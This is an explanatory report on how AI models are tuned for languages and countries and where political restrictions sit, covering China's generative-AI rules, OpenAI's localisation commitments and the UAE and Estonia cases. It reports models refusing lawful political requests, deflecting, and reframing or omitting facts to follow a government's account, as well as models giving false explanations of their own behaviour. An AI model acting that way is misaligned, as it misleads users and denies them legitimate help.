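# Language-specific tuning and regional content restrictions in multilingual AI products

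## How a model is adapted to a language or country, and where a restriction can sit

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from text and uses them to answer requests. It can answer the same political question differently in two languages. For *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues asked models which side is justified in the dispute between Greece and Türkiye over islands in the Aegean. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, favoured Greece when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish. Across seven such issues involving countries with different languages, the models' answers reversed in 36.7% of cases.

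One such pair of answers proves little, because small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages and measured where each model's neutral text fell between its own arguments for and against. Differences among prompts given to the same model on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of the variation. In the remaining systematic variation, though, language mattered about five times as much as the choice of model. Some models answer yes-or-no questions much more consistently across languages than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that, on questions from Swiss popular votes, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages 97.9% of the time, while a model from the French company Mistral did so only 50% of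 the time.

Companies also deliberately change models for particular countries. Localisation covers all the changes that fit a product to a country, including its language, laws, curriculum and customs. The version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates is an example. Localisation often includes language-specific tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on material in one language or dialect. Some of these changes limit what the model will say about politics, and they can do so without anyone intending it. Following a request through a product shows how this happens.

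### The path of a request

Much of a model's answer depends on work that the developer finished before the user typed anything. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large collection of text. This sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so whatever shaped the text also shapes the weights. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gave a small open model extra pretraining on 64,000 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. The model had answered in Chinese that China is an autocracy, but after the extra training it called China a democratic country, although nobody had given it a rule about the subject.

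Next, developers train the model further on examples, ratings or rewards. This step, called post-training, shapes how the model answers and what it declines. The weights then stay fixed while people use the product.

When a request arrives, the service may first work out the user's country, usually from the internet address, and apply a location rule, which covers only users in that country. The operator's software puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. An input filter, which is a separate program or model, can block the request. If the request passes, the model generates an answer, which an output filter can block or replace before the user sees it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, met such a block when a platform serving Alibaba's Qwen models returned a content-review error instead of an answer. *Are LLMs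 Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, switched off the cloud hosts' filters so that its tests measured the underlying models.

| Place | Who controls it | Whom it affects | Does it travel with a copy of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The developer selects the text; governments and publishers influence what text exists | Everyone who uses the model, most strongly in the language of that text | Yes, in the weights |
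| Post-training | The developer, or anyone who later tunes an open model | Everyone who uses that version | Yes, in the weights |
| System prompt | The product's operator | Users of that product | No, unless the developer packages a default prompt with the download |
| Input filter | The operator or the cloud host | Users whose requests trigger it | No |
| The model as it runs | Whoever hosts it, through settings such as how much randomness to allow | Users of that host | The weights do; the host's settings do not |
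| Output filter | The operator or the cloud host | Users whose answers trigger it | No |
| Location rule | The operator, sometimes at a government's demand | Users whom the service places in that country | No |

System prompts, filters, location rules and product settings are direct configuration, meaning somebody sets the restriction explicitly, outside the weights. The last column matters because many companies build on models they did not make. As Liu and colleagues point out, a restriction in the serving software applies only to the provider's own service, while one in the weights carries over to every copy and every later tuning run. A bank's help desk and an independent writing app may share one underlying model, and the Oversight Board warns that both may inherit its tendency to avoid a subject and find it hard to override. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers both an app and a downloadable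 model, so a restriction on its service could be in the serving software or in the weights.

### How tuning changes the weights

The simplest kind of post-training uses supervised examples. The developer collects requests paired with good answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. Suppose a company wants a model to write a Gulf dialect well and hires local writers to answer 20,000 questions. If the writers decline every question about the royal family, the model learns to decline those questions too, though the company may have wanted it to learn only the dialect.

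In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they pick. In a common version, developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices and use it to score new answers, so that a few thousand human judgements can be applied to far more cases. Raters who find criticism of a head of state rude, or fear that it is illegal, will push the model towards silence or praise even if their instructions never mention politics.

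*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that both kinds of training rewrite the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate safety layer that could be removed to leave a neutral model.

Low-rank adaptation comes closer to one. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set. A model stores its weights in large grids, or matrices. For a grid *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the method learns two thin grids, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), and the model then uses

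*W′ = W + BA*

in place of *W*. The thin grids hold 65,536 numbers against nearly 17 million in the original, or about 0.4%. This makes it cheap to produce a separate adaptation for each language or client. It also blurs the line between weights and configuration. An operator can keep the added set in its own file and load it for one country only, or can merge it into *W*, after which it travels with every copy like any other training. Small changes of this sort are enough to matter politically: Alali and colleagues note that researchers have aligned models with a chosen ideology by adjusting a small subset of weights.

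Distillation trains one model, the student, on another's answers. The developer sends the older model many requests and uses the replies as supervised examples, which requires no access to that model's weights. Any refusals and slanted accounts in the replies become part of the training data unless someone removes them. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, cites research showing that restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 model carried over to models distilled from it. A company that distills a model for its reasoning ability could therefore acquire another country's restrictions without realizing it.

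### Language, location, subject and origin

Reports that a chatbot "censors in Chinese" or "censors in China" often do not distinguish between the language of the prompt, the user's location, the country under discussion and the developer's home country. Each can vary while the other three stay the same.

For language, the cleanest comparison is between two scripts of Chinese. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones, and the same sentence can be written in either without changing its grammar or meaning. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) asked ChatGPT in both scripts about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The Simplified answer focused on farming, music and festivals and ended with "some tense relations" between Uyghurs and Han people, while the Traditional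 answer described surveillance, camps and genocide. They propose that the difference comes from what they call censorship bias, a tilt that a model acquires by learning from text shaped by censorship.

To isolate the effect of the country under discussion, Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models refused far more often when the setting was China than when it was a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Oversight Board found a related pattern in ten models from American and Chinese companies. The models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and poems about five countries with permissive speech laws, against 34% for five with restrictive ones. Neither the language nor the user's location can account for the gap, because the Board sent every request in English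 from an Australian internet address. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand on the ground that it could not violate "lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting a monarch. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, since models often give confident but false explanations of their behaviour.

The developer's home country has its own effect on how often a model refuses. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and foreign developers was larger than the difference between languages. Local law, training text, staff and market all vary with home country, so a comparison of developers cannot show which of these caused the difference.

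None of these four studies varied the user's location, which needs separate treatment. For example, a service might be open to users in both Shenzhen, in mainland China, and Toronto. One person in each city sends the same question in Simplified Chinese, and a third person, also in Shenzhen, sends it in English.

| Kind of restriction | Simplified Chinese from Shenzhen | Simplified Chinese from Toronto | English from Shenzhen |
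|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt learned from censored Chinese text | Reached | Reached | Reached more weakly |
| Refusal of a topic, trained into the weights | Reached | Reached | Reached if the training carries over into English |
| System prompt used across the whole service | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Filter that matches phrases in Simplified Chinese | Reached | Reached | Missed |
| Location rule for mainland China | Reached | Missed | Reached |

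The English entry in the first row is "more weakly" because the extra pretraining by Waight and colleagues affected answers in Chinese most but also shifted answers in English. The person in Toronto lives under Canadian law but still encounters every restriction except the location rule. Ahmed and colleagues found censorship bias in popular models that are not available in mainland China, so the people who encounter that bias are largely Chinese speakers abroad.

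Only the location rule follows a border. Social media companies have used the same method, known as geo-blocking, to withhold a post in the country whose law forbids it while leaving it visible elsewhere. This rule is imprecise too, because it covers visitors as well as residents, so a Canadian visiting Shenzhen falls under it on arrival.

Comparing the answers in the example may also help tell the causes apart. If the two Chinese-language answers differ consistently over many attempts, a location rule is a likely reason. If they match each other but differ from the English one, the cause is tied to language and could be the training text, a tuning run or a filter's list of phrases.

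### The forms a restricted answer takes

Suppose police in an invented country, Velmora, shot eleven marchers dead on a bridge in May, and a user asks an AI system what happened there. In a refusal, the system openly declines to answer: "I can't discuss this event." In a deflection, it avoids the request without declining: "For reliable information on public events, please visit the Interior Ministry's website." In reframing, it answers but adopts the government's account: "In May, security forces restored order after rioters seized the bridge." In an omission, it leaves out the killings: "The bridge opened in 1931. A large march crossed it in May, and traffic resumed the next day."

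These differ most in how easily a user can notice them. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who reads the sentence about rioters has no reason to. Researchers can miss this kind of reframing too. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 21,708 answers from models that handle images as well as text. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the open refusals but only 4.6% of the answers that advanced a government's narrative. Omission is even harder to interpret. Nearly 85% of the answers left out an expected fact or got one wrong, mostly through ordinary incompleteness, so a missing fact is poor evidence of censorship unless the model includes similar facts about other countries.

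Published refusal rates should also be compared with care, because researchers draw the line between refusal and evasion differently. The Oversight Board counted dodged questions as refusals. Liu and colleagues coded deflection separately and found that Chinese-developed models refused less and deflected more when the request was in Chinese, which makes them look less restricted by the study's main measure. Ko calls a flat refusal "hard" censorship and an evasive answer "soft" censorship. Yang and colleagues use "deflection" differently, to mean pointing to other countries' faults or balancing a documented fact against a denial.

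### What is in dispute

People who agree on how these methods work still disagree about where a national restriction belongs. Supporters of localisation want models that fit each country's language, institutions and customs, and accept that this involves some limits. Others go further and argue that a model offered in a country should follow that country's speech rules, as other media there must. Human-rights critics object to restrictions that users cannot see, especially when they affect people whom the law in question does not govern. Another group would permit some national restrictions if the operator configures them directly and keeps them out of the weights. Much of the disagreement depends on three factual questions: whether the political differences between answers come from training text or deliberate restriction, whether a restriction trained into a model stays within its intended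 topic, language and country, and whether explicit configuration works more reliably than training.

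## The case for adapting models to each country

Most governments cannot build a leading AI model, so their schools, courts and ministries will depend on one built elsewhere. Supporters of localisation accept a foreign model but want it to work well in the country's language and answer according to its laws and curriculum. A tenant in Tallinn who asks how much notice her landlord must give needs an answer based on Estonian law, and she could lose her flat if she relies on a fluent answer based on Californian law.

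### Dependence on models built elsewhere

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are out of reach for every country except the United States and China, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). Estonia ran into this limit while planning AI Leap, its national programme for AI in schools. Riin Saadjärv, head of education technology at the education ministry, said in The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that no suitable European model was available. The ministry had opened talks with the French company Mistral, but its product could not yet do what the ministry wanted. OpenAI and Google instead signed agreements that bar them from training their models on students' data.

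In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered partner governments help with data centres and a version of ChatGPT customised for their citizens' national language and culture (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it said includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, though OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the deal as rooted in democratic values.

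Supporters also argue that, regardless of language, a country that uses a foreign model unchanged gets another society's defaults. As Lin explains, no neutral model lies underneath the training. In a risk assessment that AI Leap commissioned and published in 2026, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics listed "value drift" among 12 risks. This happens when an app controlled by an outside provider conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Another risk is that the app may draw too little on Estonian teaching materials and culture, and so threaten the language.

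According to the assessment, these scenarios may never happen. A domestic system also carries risks, since it might be worse and less secure than one that runs on a foreign cloud service. Localisation is a compromise between the two sets of risks. The country gets a strong model with some local adaptation, but the provider can still raise the price or suffer an outage.

### How well general models handle other languages

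The language argument is the easiest to test. In *MMLU-ProX* (2025), Xuan, Yang and colleagues tested 36 models on the same 11,829 exam questions in 29 languages. The models did well in languages with plenty of training text and much worse in those with little, especially African ones. In an early version of the test, the best models scored above 70% in English and around 40% in Swahili. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap. But translated exam questions leave out much of what localisation is for, since a model can answer them all correctly in Swahili without knowing anything about Tanzanian tenancy law.

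Arabic speakers mostly write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic and talk in regional dialects, which differ enough that a Moroccan and an Emirati may struggle to understand each other. In *AL-QASIDA* (2025), Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues tested nine models in eight dialects and found that the models understood dialect better than they produced it. This was mainly because the models tended not to write in dialect, rather than because they lacked fluency, and a few examples in the prompt largely corrected the problem. The researchers suspect that ordinary post-training, which rewards polished formal prose, contributes to this tendency.

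If they are right, a model may already hold much of the dialect it needs, and a modest amount of tuning could bring it out. Similarly, a person familiar with OpenAI's methods told Albergotti that the company tunes for dialects with small changes that make better use of samples already in the pretraining data. This strengthens the case for localisation by making adaptation cheap. It also means that a government can get a model that uses its dialect without asking for any change in how the model handles politics.

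Evidence on the Emirati dialect is thin. *Potential Use of ChatGPT-4 for Translating the Emirati Dialect Into English* examined an older model on five passages containing 39 words and phrases, with four bilingual raters. Translation into English tests whether a model understands the dialect, but not whether it can write replies that sound local to Emiratis.

The case for language-specific tuning is also much stronger for Khmer or a Gulf Arabic dialect than for German. GPT-5.4 gave nearly identical answers to Swiss voters' questions in four national languages, which suggests that a strong general model can already be consistent across well-documented European languages, although consistency is only one part of quality.

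### Three regional models

Some countries and regions have built or adapted their own models. Techmgzn's *UAE Company G42 Will Soon Launch Three ChatGPT Platforms* reported that Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, complained in 2023 that the big developers did not serve Arabic at all. That year a G42 subsidiary and partners released Jais, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion parameters.

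In *Jais and Jais-chat*, Sengupta, Sahu and colleagues (2023) describe how they built Jais. They pretrained the model from scratch on about 116 billion words and word fragments of Arabic, and on more than twice as much English and computer code, because there was too little good Arabic text to train a capable model on its own. They then tuned it on roughly ten million pairs of requests and answers in the two languages. They trained the chat model to decline harmful requests, and added a system prompt, separate classifiers and keyword filters to the public web service. Anyone who downloaded the model got the trained refusals, which were part of its weights, but not the service's filters.

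AI Singapore, a national research programme, saved money by building SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asia, on open models that Meta and Google had already trained. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team continued the pretraining on text in 11 languages used in the region, including Indonesian, Thai, Burmese and Khmer, then tuned the result on instructions and preferences and merged several versions into one. In the notes that accompany SEA-LION releases, AI Singapore warns that the models have had no safety alignment and tells developers to do their own, which leaves many decisions about sensitive topics to them. This makes some sense for a regional model, because one country's rules would not suit its neighbours. Thailand, for example, punishes insults to its king, while the Philippines has no monarchy. But the approach also means that SEA-LION may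 keep some behaviour from the American models it was built on.

In 2025, the Indian company Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a Mistral model that it had post-trained further for ten Indian languages. For the supervised examples, Sarvam generated answers with existing models, filtered them and then adjusted them to be less biased and more culturally relevant. Answers about weddings or school meals may well need such adjustments, but the same step could just as easily alter an answer about Kashmir. "Culturally relevant" is too vague for an outsider to know which changes Sarvam considered acceptable.

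The three projects added local material at different stages, which affects what each inherits from other developers. Jais's makers selected its training text from the beginning. SEA-LION and Sarvam-M started from another developer's model and changed some of that developer's choices. None of these methods requires a political restriction, but each creates an opportunity to add one.

### Estonia's student app

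Estonia is the most developed example of OpenAI's approach. The AI Leap app uses ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for educational institutions. The education ministry and university researchers helped tailor it, and it has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

The Estonian app differs most visibly from the ordinary ChatGPT in how it teaches. A student who asks ChatGPT for an essay on Greek gods gets one. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes how the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The developers continually test the app against 19 criteria drawn up by Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it helps a student to plan. This is a restriction, since the app at first withholds an essay that the underlying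 model could easily write. But students can see the restriction, teachers can explain it, and it doesn't change the facts students are given about Greek gods.

It is less clear whether the app works. Park's (2026) Korean-language summary of OpenAI's report on education, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, reports that 182 respondents gave the app an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5. Its net promoter score, the share of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the share who would not, was −27.5. Students may dislike the app because it makes them do their own homework, so a low score does not show that it teaches badly. OpenAI warns governments against treating usage or satisfaction as evidence of learning, and it reported no measured learning gains. Estonia is still expanding the programme across general and vocational education, according to a November 2026 notice in Eurydice's *Estonia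 AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching*.

The Estonian project is relatively uncontroversial politically. Its makers describe changes to teaching and curriculum, and the foundation that runs it paid outside ethicists to look for faults and published their findings. An app like this is the strongest practical argument for localisation, but it does not show what happens when the customer also cares how the model describes the government.

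### What OpenAI lets localisation change

In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, OpenAI says that useful AI should speak with local accents, respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values. It limits this in products that it offers directly to consumers, where localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

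OpenAI promises that when a law requires it to leave something out of a ChatGPT answer, it will tell the user in that answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It makes a similar promise for anything it adds. This commitment is unusually specific, and neither a general warning on a help page nor a vague apology that the assistant cannot discuss the subject would satisfy it.

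A promise to disclose omissions is also hard to keep if the restriction is in the model's weights. When a filter removes a paragraph, the software records the removal and can trigger a notice. But if the model has been trained to leave that paragraph out, its answer looks ordinary and the service has no record that a fact is missing. OpenAI would have to train the model to disclose its omissions, then check that it did so reliably.

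The statement is based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Rules at the "root" level always hold. Instructions from OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by those from developers who build on its models, and then those from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted some swearing.

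In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) says that localisation in its consumer products should never override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February statement leaves that exception out of its sentence on binding rules, although its promise about legally required omissions implies that some will occur. Under the exception, OpenAI could comply with a law that protects a country's ruler from criticism even if this made an answer less balanced, and the user's remaining protection would be a notice of the omission.

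OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, repeats the company's related commitment never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. These are all statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges in the October edition that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present a set of tests the company has since built to measure how closely its models do so. Publishing results from the same kind of test on a localised version would let outsiders judge whether localisation had preserved the balance of facts.

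### The version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its statement, Albergotti reported that the company was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. OpenAI officials told him this version was for the country's government. He expected it to be fluent in the local dialect and wrote that it might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

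That last claim comes from a single unnamed source and concerns only what the customer wanted, so it does not establish that OpenAI agreed. But the customer is in a strong position to ask. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that MGX, an investment company G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and that OpenAI was seeking more money from the region when it signed further Emirati deals in November 2026.

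OpenAI does not plan to retrain a whole model for the UAE because that would cost too much. Albergotti writes that the company instead adds new layers through post-training. He may mean a low-rank adaptation for the Emirati government alone, or he may be loosely describing ordinary tuning. It is unclear from the article which he means, and the difference would determine how easily OpenAI could remove a political change later.

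People in the UAE will still have the global ChatGPT, which OpenAI plans to run much as it does elsewhere, except where Emirati law prohibits certain content. In those cases, the company intends to follow the law and tell the user that a restriction applies. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request breaks local law. An Emirati official could therefore have access to both the global ChatGPT, with its announced legal limits, and a government version whose limits nobody has described in public.

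The writer Amrani (2026) found it odd that the UAE did not rely on the models it had developed itself, even if they were less advanced. The country appears to want both its own models and foreign ones. Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) lists a local developer of Arabic models among the first 17 partners in a federal AI platform, alongside Microsoft, IBM and Google Cloud. Buying from several suppliers gives the government access to stronger foreign systems without making it fully dependent on them. It also improves the government's bargaining position, since a supplier that refuses a request may lose work to one that accepts it.

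The localised ChatGPT does not seem to have launched publicly by early December 2026, though OpenAI's other business in the country has grown quickly. On 2 November, OpenAI signed four agreements with Abu Dhabi organisations, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*. They cover the national oil company, the sovereign investor Mubadala and a project to help officials check permit applications. OpenAI also agreed to work with a G42 subsidiary for five years on AI for government, business and education. The article, which came from the state news agency, mentions neither a dialect version of ChatGPT nor any limits on content. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, quotes an Abu Dhabi official as saying the partnership began early in the year. The timing matches the February report but does not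 show that the permit project grew out of the localised chatbot.

### When a government wants a viewpoint with the dialect

A government that pays for a model in its local dialect may also ask for the model's output to reflect the government's opinions. How OpenAI responds depends on who runs the product.

| Commitment | OpenAI's own consumer products | Products run by other organisations |
|---|---|---|
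| No use for severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance | Applies | Applies |
| No use for manipulation, for excluding people on a large scale or for eroding participation in civic processes | Applies | Applies |
| Protection of users' privacy | Applies | Applies |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Applies | Encouraged |
| No change to the substance or balance of facts through localisation | Applies, with an exception for legal compliance | Encouraged |
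| Notice in each answer of omitted or added content | Applies | Not promised |

OpenAI calls the commitments in the first three rows red lines and says explicitly that they cover OpenAI for Countries. The others are narrower. In the Model Spec, OpenAI encourages but does not require developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow its consumer principles, saying these may not make sense in every case. It adds that users can always turn to the consumer product for a transparent experience.

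The consumer commitments do not seem to cover a chatbot for the Emirati government or Estonia's app, which runs on an institutional subscription. The promises that most directly address political slant therefore protect someone who opens the ordinary ChatGPT in Dubai, but probably not users of these two localised versions. For those users, the most relevant protection is the red line against manipulation and the erosion of civic participation. Its wording would plainly forbid a campaign to discourage people from voting, but it is much less clear whether it forbids an assistant that describes a jailed critic only in the government's terms.

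Supporters of localisation can reasonably reply that civil servants already write in their government's voice and know who employs them. An assistant that drafts a ministry's letters in line with official policy does roughly what a press officer does, and few people would expect it to add the opposition's view to each letter. OpenAI's allowance for organisations makes sense in such cases, as it does for a bank that doesn't want its help desk to recommend competitors.

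This argument holds only while the audience stays small and knows what it is using. A pupil who asks for help with a history essay has not agreed to speak for the state, and neither has a citizen who asks a government chatbot whether a protest is legal. OpenAI's new five-year agreement in the UAE includes education, and OpenAI for Countries has offered customised versions to citizens from the beginning. Nothing published shows that the government's version will reach pupils or citizens. If it did, there would be no case for treating it as an internal office tool, and the consumer commitments would be the natural ones to apply.

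The permit project suggests a better standard for political limits as well. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that when the system checks a food import, officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision themselves. A viewpoint trained into a model can't be traced this way. A government that expects its software to cite the rule for rejecting an import could also expect it to cite the rule for withholding a fact.

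One way to distinguish requests for local adaptation from requests for political restrictions is to ask whether a user living abroad would still need the change. An Emirati student in London has as much use for her own dialect as her cousin in Abu Dhabi does, and she may also need to know about Emirati law and schools. She has no comparable need for the government's opinion of its critics. The arguments from language, law and custom justify providing the dialect and local knowledge wherever she lives, but a limit on political speech needs a separate justification, usually that the country's law requires it.

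## The case for making models follow national speech rules

The simplest justification a government can give for political limits in an AI model is that the limits are already law. Broadcasters and social media platforms have to obey a country's speech rules, and a popular chatbot can reach as many people as they do. On this view, a model that answers millions of people should follow the same rules, even though software rather than an editor chooses its words.

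Another argument concerns who decides what a chatbot may say. Suppose a Californian company offers a chatbot in Germany and ignores the German ban on denying the Holocaust. The company replaces a national rule with its own, which may come from American law, commercial caution or the opinions of its staff. Germans can vote for politicians who will keep or repeal the ban, but they have no vote on the company's content policy.

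China has carried this view further than any other large AI producer, with a law, an approval process and numerical tests.

### China's 2023 measures

China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. That July, its internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The measures took effect on 15 August and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2, as translated in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the domestic public.

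Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans incitement to subvert the state, overturn the socialist system or split the country, along with content that endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Many countries punish some kinds of incitement, but harm to the nation's image is a much broader category that could include an accurate account of a police shooting.

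Pan and Xu describe the procedure in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*. A company must ensure that its training data is lawful, screen out illegal content and retrain its models to prevent more of it. The company must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before release if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which could describe almost any general chatbot. Under Article 21, violations are punishable under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information.

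The government makes companies police their own products, as it does with social media, rather than checking every answer itself. It supervises the companies and can fine them or shut them down. Pan and Xu cite a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, that specialised teams from the regulator audited models for "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. The regulator also ran an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025. It later reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight, had improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content.

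### Filing and registration

Under Chinese rules, a company that offers its own model to the public files with the national regulator, while one that only connects its app to a model already on file registers with a local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 services added in September and October included three that run on phones and one designed for humanlike interaction.

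The list is growing faster. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026. Foreign companies use the process too. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a November report that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had completed a filing extending it to tablets and laptops.

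An app must show which model it uses and that model's filing number, in a prominent place or on its product page. Users can therefore learn that the model has been through the official process, but they can't tell from the number which subjects it avoids. The totals also leave out how many applications the regulator rejected.

### How the technical standard tests a model

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical limits on how often a model may violate Article 4, which gives none itself. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the filing and registration process. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the organisations that drafted the standard include the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu,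 Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

The standard names 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values and largely repeat Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 range from copyright and privacy to unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Assessors test for these risks with a list of keywords and three banks of questions.

| Test material | Minimum size | How often it must change | Result needed to pass |
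|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | Weekly | None; filters and spot checks use the list |
| Questions that test for risky content | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | It refuses no more than 5% |

Assessors draw a sample of at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. With samples of exactly 300, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the acceptable ones. All three banks must cover every language the service supports, so a Chinese chatbot that also works in English has to pass in English too.

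The bank of acceptable questions must include China's political system, history, ethnic groups, national image and heroic martyrs. This protects against overblocking, because a developer cannot pass by blocking all questions about Chinese politics. But the model must also discuss sensitive history without harming the nation's image. An answer can meet both requirements by leaving out an event or adopting the government's account, so the two tests together may reward omission and reframing, even though the standard requires neither.

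The protection is weaker for specialised products. The developer of a model built for a single field may leave irrelevant subjects out of the bank of acceptable questions, but must then add them to the bank of questions the model should refuse. A cooking assistant might have to decline a question about the Qing dynasty that a general chatbot must answer.

The 90% requirement is in the standard's main text, while the bank sizes and both refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The whole standard is recommended rather than compulsory, as "GB/T" indicates, but a company that needs to complete its filing still has good reason to meet all of these numbers. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release models quickly.

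The standard also sets the number and type of questions without publishing them, so a citizen who reads Article 4 still cannot look up what a chatbot must refuse to discuss.

### Why developers use both training and filters

Before pretraining begins, the standard requires a developer to sample each source of text and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer must then filter all the text it keeps, and at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items must pass a final human inspection. A developer that uses foreign text, which includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it with domestic text in a reasonable proportion. Censored domestic media can therefore influence the model even if the developer never trains it to refuse anything.

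Post-training matters because the 90% requirement applies to the model's original output, before other software processes it. An output filter cannot make a failing model pass, so the developer has to change the weights. The standard suggests further training on safety examples, and using a bank of risky questions to improve the model before testing it again. It is less clear whether a block by a filter would count towards the 95% refusal rate.

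Training alone isn't enough. A model that barely passes may still give a prohibited answer to one test question in ten. The keyword list also changes every week. A company can add a new protest slogan to a filter in an afternoon, whereas an important model update requires a new safety assessment. The standard separately requires services to screen what users type and to suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. A model that runs on a phone must include a keyword filter that checks its answers and updates when the phone is online.

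The standard gives developers a clear reason to restrict political answers, but this does not prove that it caused the restrictions found in Chinese models. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot establish whether it did.

### Demands on chatbots in other countries

The United States has no equivalent of China's approval process, but its federal government has also begun to make demands about the political content of AI answers, starting with the models it buys. Executive Order 14319 bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Arnold & Porter, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). A company can avoid this condition by giving up the sale, but one that sells the same model to everyone may find it cheaper to change the model for all its customers.

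It is also difficult to check whether a model meets the condition. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, points out in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that agencies cannot inspect the training data of the models they buy, because procurement rules do not require companies to report it.

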